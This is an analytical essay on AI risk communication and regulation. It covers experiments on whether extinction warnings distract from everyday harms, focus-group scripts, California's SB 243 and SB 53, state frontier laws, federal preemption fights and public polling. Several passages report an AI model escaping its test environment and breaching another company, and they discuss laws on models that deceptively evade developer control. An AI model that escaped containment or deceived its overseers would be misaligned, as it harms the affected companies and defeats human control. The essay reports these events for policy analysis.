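Even if the whole relationship were causal, a message that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations would raise support for a ban by about 0.12 standard deviations (0.59 × 0.2), or about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. Perceived risk and support for a ban can therefore be strongly correlated across the population even if any one message raises support only slightly.

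People who see more risk from AI also don't always show more support for regulation. Roniger noted that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others did but supported regulating it less. Their distrust of government agencies could explain this, which would fit what the conservatives in the dial tests said about bureaucracy.

Whether fear of AI leads people to support a law may depend on what they think of the law itself. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European survey data, found that people's support for legal rules depended largely on whether they thought existing policy went far enough. Bullock's team found that people with more trust in government were more likely to want AI slowed or banned, and two of the three questions in their measure of trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The relationship was weaker when the team used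 only the question that mentions trust by name. Both findings are also correlations, but they are consistent with Roniger's experiment. An advocate who warns of extinction would be wise to explain why current law does not prevent it and how the new law would.

### What do people who reject the warning say?

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the objections in people's own words. In 2023 Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction and asked whether they agreed and why. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

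| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Climate change will kill us much sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI against their own people are the greater danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | Someone can shut the computer off |
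| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it and not be so gloomy |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | It has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |

The most common objection arose from the statement's comparison of AI with other risks. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. But many people brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. People below the median age of 30 raised the most common objection more often (43%) than older people did (28%). Older people more often said that AI would not cause extinction, but that gap was smaller and only just significant.

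These shares describe a minority of respondents. People who said that other problems matter more made up about 11% of all respondents, and those who denied that AI would cause extinction about 7%. The participants came from an online panel that was younger than the population, so the national figures could differ. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, so someone who says that a computer can be switched off may keep the same view after learning why that could be difficult.

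Events since 2023 have weakened some of the objections. After the Hugging Face incident, it is harder to argue that AI is not yet a threat or that people will always control it. That may be why the incident worked so well as a message in the dial tests, where several participants compared it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator* without dismissing it. An experiment could test this by describing the incident only to people who had first raised one of those two objections.

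The same story is a much weaker answer to someone who thinks climate change is more urgent. Evidence that AI is dangerous won't settle that disagreement, which is about what governments should address first. But advocates may not need to win that argument, because a voter who cares most about the climate can still support a law on AI safety testing.

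## Do the two kinds of warning help or hinder each other?

Warnings of catastrophe don't seem to make people take everyday harms less seriously. The best evidence comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which found no consistent sign of this effect. Researchers know much less about whether warnings of everyday harms make people take catastrophe less seriously. It is also unclear which warning should come first. Focus groups in 2026 responded well to a script that began with everyday harms and moved on to catastrophe, but the organisers didn't test the reverse order.

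### Two theories of distraction

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harm AI already does. It became prominent in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender argued that the attention should go instead to existing dangers, naming wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* proposes that the distraction occurs because people and institutions can attend to only so much at once and take cues from one another about what matters.

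*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. On this argument, such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

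Swoboda and Uuk's team found no evidence that extinction talk had caused the rise in hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. The extra money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the team's reasoning about investment is sound. It shows only that the critics haven't proved their case.

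If attention is scarce, warnings about chatbots and children could also crowd out warnings about catastrophe. A parliament that has just passed a law on age checks might feel it has dealt with AI. A voter who decides that the real problem is job loss might accept any AI system, however dangerous, if its maker pays to retrain workers.

Both theories resemble what psychologists call a finite pool of worry, the idea that worrying more about one threat leaves less worry for others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, tested this by surveying 1,858 people in Britain before the COVID-19 pandemic, in April 2019, and during it, in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*,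 a review, cites evidence that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to media coverage of it all decreased during the pandemic. The review concludes that the evidence for a finite pool is mixed.

People may talk less about a threat without fearing it less, so a survey of fears could miss some of the distraction that critics have in mind. AI also differs from the pandemic example because the everyday harms and the catastrophe come from the same technology. Evidence that AI is dangerous in one way could make it seem more dangerous in others, whereas a virus gives people no reason to think that climate change is worse.

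### What did headlines about catastrophe do?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis directly in three preregistered online experiments in 2024. Each experiment had different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were all about catastrophe, another's about everyday harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

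Across the three experiments, participants rated whether AI is capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from those of the control group. An adjusted p-value below 0.05 means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, even allowing for the large number of comparisons.

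| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause everyday harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of everyday harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
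| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of everyday harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The February gain of 0.28 equals seven points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is large for five headlines. Six of the seven changes in people's ratings of everyday harms were also positive, though only one of the six is clearly more than chance. If catastrophe headlines distracted people from everyday harms, most of those changes should have been negative.

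The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which deserves more attention than the paper's title might suggest. If distraction happens, it would naturally appear in the impact rating. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may still think that AI spreads misinformation but feel that misinformation matters less by comparison. The adjusted p-value is just above the usual threshold for significance.

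The June experiment was meant to check such results, and the fall did not recur. Its p-value before adjustment was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so the true effect in June probably lay between −0.18 and +0.40. With equal weight given to each experiment, the average fall is about 0.16, or less than two points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Still, the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May sample was British, and each person in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas people in June rated them all. Either difference might help explain the gap. A campaigner can reasonably conclude that any such distraction is small, but not that it is zero.

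#### Ratings of risk are not the same as worry

University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support only the narrower claim that, in June, people thought AI more capable of causing everyday harms than catastrophic ones and thought everyday harms more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds about equally. None of the three questions measured worry, and a person can think biased hiring software far more likely than extinction but still worry more about extinction.

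Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers. They could give every one a 9, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time for debate. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the outcomes in the first two experiments. They also asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, about support for AI policies. But the article reports effects only on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether reading about catastrophe made people more or less willing to back a rule on deepfakes.

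The experiments also measured people's reactions just after they had read a single set of headlines. They can't show what happens after months of coverage, or how editors, legislators and funders respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions neglect some harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

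Events in 2023 gave mixed evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract institutions from everyday harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. At the Bletchley Park summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic threats. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. He also thinks the distraction hasn't happened among advocacy groups, because those focused on AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to work together.

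### Do everyday warnings crowd out catastrophe?

Hoes and Gilardi could have answered this question too, because one of their groups read only about everyday harms. The article charts that group's average ratings in June beside everyone else's, but it does not estimate how the everyday headlines changed views of catastrophe. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate this effect.

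The result may not hold in reverse. A system that could wipe out humanity could presumably also put people out of work, so a warning about catastrophe makes one about everyday harms more believable. But a story about a chatbot that gives foolish medical advice could make AI seem too stupid to take over anything. The person who rejected the extinction statement because Siri can't take dictation held a similar view. A warning about job loss depends on AI being capable, so it should fit better with a warning about losing control. No experiment here has compared everyday harms that come from AI's weaknesses with those that come from its strengths.

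The limited evidence suggests that warnings about one kind of AI risk more often increase concern about the other than reduce it. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a text about AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. In one by Jungherr and colleagues, a text about election deception raised support for halting powerful AI altogether. This evidence is only indirect, because neither text mentioned extinction and neither experiment measured belief in it.

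People also connect the two kinds of harm. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed American voters and AI experts about 18 scenarios. Voters tended to link the likelihood of misuse with that of political and economic harm, and those in turn with catastrophe, while experts mostly judged the same risks separately. This could be how concern about a scam grows into concern about something larger, but it could equally mean that some people are pessimistic about everything.

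*From paperclips to bombs* looked for crowding out over time on LessWrong, a forum where many members have long worried about extinction. It found that tangible risks took up a larger share of the discussion after the release of ChatGPT, and somewhat more after GPT-4. Most writers there still covered the whole range of risks, and the forum continued to discuss extinction. But these writers are among the people least likely to forget about catastrophe, and legislators with little time for AI might behave differently.

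#### Did anger about data centres help a warning of extinction?

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon's audience was readier to believe the worst of AI companies because it was already angry with them over an everyday grievance. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates.

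The timing fits the theory, but other things had also changed. OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. An episode from July also counts against the theory. Data centres were already unpopular when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for pacing AI development, but by Lichtenberg's account, the political response did not match the one in September.

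Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it more because it seems plausible. A cascade can start with something as arbitrary as which accounts first shared a post, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If that is what happened, Coxon's post might have done just as well in a year without anger about data centres.

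### A script that starts with everyday harms

Engagious built its dial tests around the idea that one warning can prepare people for the other. Engagious expected that a speaker would first have to address people's present concerns about AI, and could then use the credibility gained to introduce catastrophe and argue for regulation. It tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August 2026. The version it recommends has four steps:

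1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. Six rules that the government should adopt because the companies aren't taking safety seriously.

Under those rules, the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

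Participants in the first round backed all six rules regardless of their views on catastrophe, so their support did not depend on fearing it. But the script covered jobs and children first, so the result can't show how much support the rules would have had without those subjects.

The first round also suggests that starting with everyday harms is not enough. Engagious had planned that order in advance, yet the AI executives' warnings of catastrophe still did not convince conservatives. Any credibility the opening earned did not carry over to a prediction from the head of an AI company.

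#### Why did a real incident work better?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). After this story replaced the executives' warnings, conservatives as well as liberals found the danger plausible. Engagious had not expected to need a real example, and it calls the effect sizable.

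The announcement came a week before the first round, so the news was already public when the earlier script failed. Most participants still hadn't heard it by the second round, so a general change in mood is less likely to explain the improvement. Campaigners also can't assume the public has heard of even a dramatic incident.

However, the comparison changes both the type of evidence and its source. The executives made a forecast, whereas the incident had already happened. The executives also run the companies criticised in the script, so a listener could suspect them of advertising their products. A warning from a scientist with nothing to sell might have worked better with conservatives, but Engagious did not report testing one.

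People can be just as suspicious of the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes hostile replies to a Bluesky post about the breach. Some people called it a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful. Others said there was nothing to fear because software has no intentions, or because the model was only imitating stories about hackers from its training data. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the marketing claim ridiculous, since OpenAI lost control of its models and law enforcement became involved. People who reply angrily to a post aren't typical of the public, but they raised objections that the focus groups may never have heard. Engagious did test an opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, and participants disbelieved much of it. But as Engagious describes it, the script did not dispute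 the incident.

Warnings about catastrophe can also raise doubts about regulation as a remedy. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. A parent who wants a chatbot to stop encouraging self-harm has less reason to worry about what China will do. Adding a warning about catastrophe could therefore make a listener more alarmed but less satisfied with a purely national law.

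#### What the dial tests leave open about order

Everyone who heard a script heard it in the planned order, and there was no control group. The tests therefore can't show that everyday harms made the later warning more persuasive. The incident might have worked just as well if the script had opened with it.

They also cannot separate the effect of the incident from the effects of the other changes between rounds. One of these changes, the new claim that AI is dehumanising, is a particular problem for a study of order because it is part of the opening step. A better opening could have raised the reading for catastrophe even if the incident had added nothing.

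The published summary gives neither the number of participants nor any dial scores, so readers can't judge how large the improvement was. The tests better support the modest claim that a single script can contain both warnings without alienating conservatives or liberals.

### An experiment that would isolate order

To test whether the order of the warnings matters, a researcher would need a passage about everyday harms, an equally long passage about a catastrophe, and a control text. Every message would end by proposing the same rule. To avoid a ceiling effect, the rule should be one that many people still oppose, such as a temporary halt to the development of powerful AI. The researcher would randomly assign people to five groups. Those who read only one warning would also read a neutral passage, so that everyone spent about the same time reading.

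The results below are invented.

| What people read | Support for a halt |
|---|---|
| Neutral text only | 40% |
| Everyday harms only | 44% |
| Catastrophe only | 43% |
| Everyday harms, then catastrophe | 50% |
| Catastrophe, then everyday harms | 45% |

The last two groups read the same words, so the five-point difference between them comes from the order. Everyday harms add four points on their own and catastrophe adds three, so support among people who read both warnings should be 47% if neither warning influences the other. With everyday harms first, support is three points higher than that, so the warnings help each other. With catastrophe first, it is two points lower, so they hinder each other, although support is still slightly higher than with either warning alone.

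By the same standards as before, the researcher would need about 1,560 people per group, or 7,800 in all, to detect the five-point effect of order. Detecting the three-point bonus, which would show that the warnings help each other, would take about 8,550 people per group, because that calculation combines the results of four groups, each with its own random error.

The researcher could then split each group that reads about catastrophe, so that half read the executives' warnings and half read about the Hugging Face incident, with everything else unchanged. If the incident was equally effective at the start of a message and after a passage on everyday harms, campaigners would have no reason to think it needs that passage first. Another version could add the objection that the breach was a marketing stunt and test how much of the effect remains.

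The researcher should also let some participants stop after the first passage, as they could on a phone, and record how many reach the second. If half of them stop before the catastrophe appears, that half will get only the first warning, even if the full script works in a focus group.

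## Do rules won on everyday harms also cover catastrophic risk?

Rules passed to address everyday harms have so far done little about catastrophic risk. California's law on companion chatbots would neither prevent nor reveal a loss of control over AI, and the American states that regulate catastrophic risk passed separate laws to do it. Worries about everyday harms to children and musicians did support those laws indirectly in 2025, by helping to defeat a national ban on state AI rules. But a later federal deal could protect children and still cancel the states' rules on catastrophic risk.

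### Two California laws from the same session

In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws two weeks apart. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

Under SB 243, a company that offers companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in distress to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

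SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these companies.

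The law has a precise definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
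- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a chatbot encourages 60 teenagers to harm themselves over a year. SB 243 covers this, but SB 53 probably doesn't, because the injuries come from separate incidents and the chatbot did none of the three things on SB 53's list.

If an unreleased model breaks out of its test environment and hacks another company, as OpenAI's model did in July 2026, SB 243 does not apply, because no companion chatbot is involved. Even SB 53 may not require a report. If nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, the developer has to report the escape only if the model used deception to get around its controls, did so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so.

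| Duty | SB 243 (chatbots) | SB 53 (frontier developers) | Harms that this kind of duty can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | None | Developers assess catastrophic risks by their own published methods | Both, if the tests look for both |
| Incident reporting | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Both, if "incident" has a broad definition |
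| Independent audits | None | None | Both |
| Whistleblower protection | None | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | Both |
| Age limits | None, only extra protection for known minors | None | Everyday harms |
| Right of injured people to sue | Yes | No, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties | Mostly everyday harms |

Most of these duties could address both everyday harms and catastrophic risk, but the definitions in the two laws limit each duty to one or the other. For instance, SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a safety employee who reports that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But they add no protection for a colleague who reports that the company's chatbot is encouraging children to starve themselves, unless the company has also broken SB 53.

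A chatbot law could also cover catastrophic risk if it made companies pay outsiders to test every model before release for a list of dangers, and let a regulator add to that list. The list might start with self-harm and sexual content, and the regulator could later add weapons and loss of control without a new law. SB 243 does not require any tests or include such a list.

#### Did the chatbot law help the frontier law?

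The order of events and the history of SB 53 give little reason to think so. Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier law, on 29 September, before he signed SB 243 on 13 October. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 was a much narrower successor to SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harms that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. After the veto he set up a group of experts, and SB 53 was an attempt to carry out their recommendations.

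The reasons written into SB 53 concern catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and do not cover children or jobs. Newsom used softer language when he signed it. The California Governor's Office said in a press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), that the law would "enhance online safety", a phrase more common in debates about children and social media.

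The chatbot law was somewhat more popular with legislators. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 33 to 3, while LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records one of 29 to 8. News about teenagers' deaths may have helped both bills by making legislators warier of AI companies in general, but the vote counts can't show whether it did.

### How did New York and Illinois argue for their laws?

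New York passed its own frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Both laws are modelled on SB 53 and differ from each other mainly in their audit requirements. New York requires one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require an audit every year. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, a year after its law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

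The Illinois bill's sponsors argued from catastrophic risk, but they cited events that had already happened. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said that there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and that attackers had used AI against a municipal water utility. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, joked that an AI taught to fish "might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how." Citing real events is close to the approach that worked in the Engagious dial tests, where a real incident persuaded conservatives after executives' predictions had failed to.

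The bill passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. A law on catastrophic risk can therefore win nearly unanimous support without relying on arguments about child safety. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and legislators need less public pressure to pass a law that its main targets accept, so the result is weak evidence about how a stricter law would fare. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, pointed out that the audits check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company could follow a poor framework, pass its audit and release a dangerous model.

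Illinois may move in the opposite direction, from rules on catastrophic risk to rules on everyday harms. Didech said legislators would probably have to look next at AI's risks in medical care and education.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption, in which a national law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject, threatens state laws on both everyday AI harms and catastrophic risk. The campaign against preemption is therefore the best test so far of whether people worried about different harms will defend each other's rules.

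In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to block state AI laws for ten years. Attorneys general from both parties objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on copying people's voices. She then rejected it, saying it could let big technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

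Blackburn's objections concerned everyday harms, but the vote also left states free to pass laws on catastrophic risk, including SB 53, which became law three months later, and the laws in New York and Illinois. This is the clearest case of concern about everyday harms helping to protect rules on catastrophic risk. It happened because the proposed ban covered nearly all state AI laws, so anyone who wanted to save one kind had to save the others.

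The coalition was less firm than the 99 votes suggest. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Republican leaders later tried and failed to pass a ban through another bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them, as Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* describes. He also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules but leave states' child-safety protections in place. That exception gave child-safety campaigners less reason to fight preemption, but it didn't help supporters of SB 53.

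#### Could a deal satisfy one group and drop the other?

Three proposals in 2026 offered something in return for overriding state laws. The first was a House draft of 4 June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Less than a week later, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported the second, which came out of talks between the White House and senators. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the third, a Senate draft.

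| Proposal | Offered on everyday harms | Offered on catastrophic risk | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| House draft, June | No child-safety package reported | Duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks, with audits twice a year | Three-year freeze on laws aimed at developing AI models |
| White House offer, June | Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act on copying people's voices and likenesses | Nothing reported | Three-year block on state AI regulation |
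| Senate draft, September | No child-safety package reported | Duty to design products to prevent catastrophe, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

The White House offer would split the 2025 coalition. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the earlier ban in the name of children and creators, was leading the work on the text. Children and creators would each get a federal law, while California, New York and Illinois could lose their frontier rules for three years with nothing to replace them. Campaigners who had won all their support on child safety would have no obvious way to explain to their supporters why they should oppose the offer.

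The House draft would have split the coalition in the other direction. Its freeze covered laws aimed at model development, so it would have blocked SB 53 but probably spared SB 243, which regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public. In exchange, developers would have faced federal duties on catastrophic risk. Groups on both sides of the coalition disliked the draft, for different reasons. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

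Child safety has also competed with catastrophic risk for time in Congress. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a markup (a meeting to amend and vote on a bill) before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. He may have had other reasons, but experiments on individuals can't detect this kind of crowding out in institutions. The House had already passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety, as *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026) noted in July.

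In September Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the Senate draft. Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Trump still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

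#### Did child-safety campaigners defend frontier rules?

Some advocates concerned with harms to children have also taken up catastrophic risk. In December 2025 a group of parents, including some who had lost children, urged New York's governor to sign the RAISE Act without weakening it. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that studies children and family life, has repeatedly opposed federal preemption of state AI laws and has polled voters about both rogue AI and teenage suicide.

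A few politicians also work on both everyday harms and catastrophic risk. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors and another to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Such testing was one of the six rules in the Engagious scripts. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

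These examples show that the alliance exists, but nobody has yet had to sacrifice much for it. A parents' group can support a frontier law without giving up much. Turning down the Kids Online Safety Act to save SB 53 would be a major sacrifice, and no vote in Congress has forced that choice.

An alliance can also leave out catastrophic risk from the start. *As the US Midterms Approach* urges campaigners to organise around more than data centres. It lists job loss, the political power of technology companies, and damage to journalism and education, but not catastrophic risk. A movement with that programme could win all its demands and still leave the most dangerous systems untested.

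### Is Britain's Online Safety Act a precedent?

Some campaigners who want to lead with everyday harms say a narrow harm can prompt much wider rules, citing Britain as an example. Molly Russell died in 2017 at 14 after seeing a large amount of material about self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for tighter rules, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the following year.

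The Act requires online services to reduce the risks from illegal content and protect children from other harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it, and ministers can add to the list of priority offences without a new Act of Parliament. After the Grok scandal, the government extended the rules to AI chatbots, and it kept tightening them in 2026 even though more than half a million people had signed a petition for repeal. The Act is good evidence that concern for children can keep an unpopular law in force and get it extended to new technology.

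Molly Russell's case gave the campaign for the law much of its force, but it is weaker evidence that one narrow harm produced a broad law, because the law was going to be broad anyway. The government published its first plans for internet safety in October 2017, a month before she died, and its 2019 proposals already covered terrorism and child sexual abuse as well as self-harm.

The comparison with catastrophic risk may also fail because the Act regulates services and what their users encounter. Each extension has added a new kind of content or service. That could help with some misuse, because a chatbot that gives a terrorist instructions is showing content to a user. But a model can escape control inside a company before the public has used it, and then there is no service for Ofcom to regulate. To cover that danger, Parliament would have to regulate how companies develop AI, which needs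 different expertise.

Britain has a body with that expertise, the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release. Its creation came from the government's concern about catastrophic risk around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and had little to do with the Online Safety Act. By mid-2026 the government's planned AI bill had stalled, while online safety rules kept expanding. This suggests that success on child safety doesn't naturally lead to rules for frontier developers, because Britain is where that should have happened first.

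### Which rules do people want?

Public opinion doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of law. In the AI Policy Institute poll of June 2026, 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards, while 8% preferred no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned only extreme risks, namely AI that helps make biological weapons or evades human control, so most respondents supported them without hearing about children or jobs.

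Voters also wanted more than the states have passed. Asked to choose, 65% preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, and 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported whistleblower protection. But when the choice was between standards and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban.

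One poll result suggests how opposition to local data centres might turn into support for wider AI rules. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% of respondents wanted to ban data centres in their area. This fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and security standards. But the second option also promised worker retraining and transparency, so the poll can't show whether protection against extreme risks changed anyone's answer.

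Only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, but another 50% wanted states to regulate only until Congress passes a federal law. Just 20% wanted states to keep their powers regardless. Many voters might therefore accept a federal law that preempts state rules, though the poll doesn't show how strong that law would have to be.

The Institute for Family Studies asked almost 6,200 Americans whether companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*).

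| What the AI did | Share who supported major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters treated the child's death and the two large-scale dangers almost identically. A single liability law could therefore cover all three without losing much support, whereas California's two laws treat them separately. But penalties come after the harm, so they would be a poor substitute for testing when the harm could kill most of the population.

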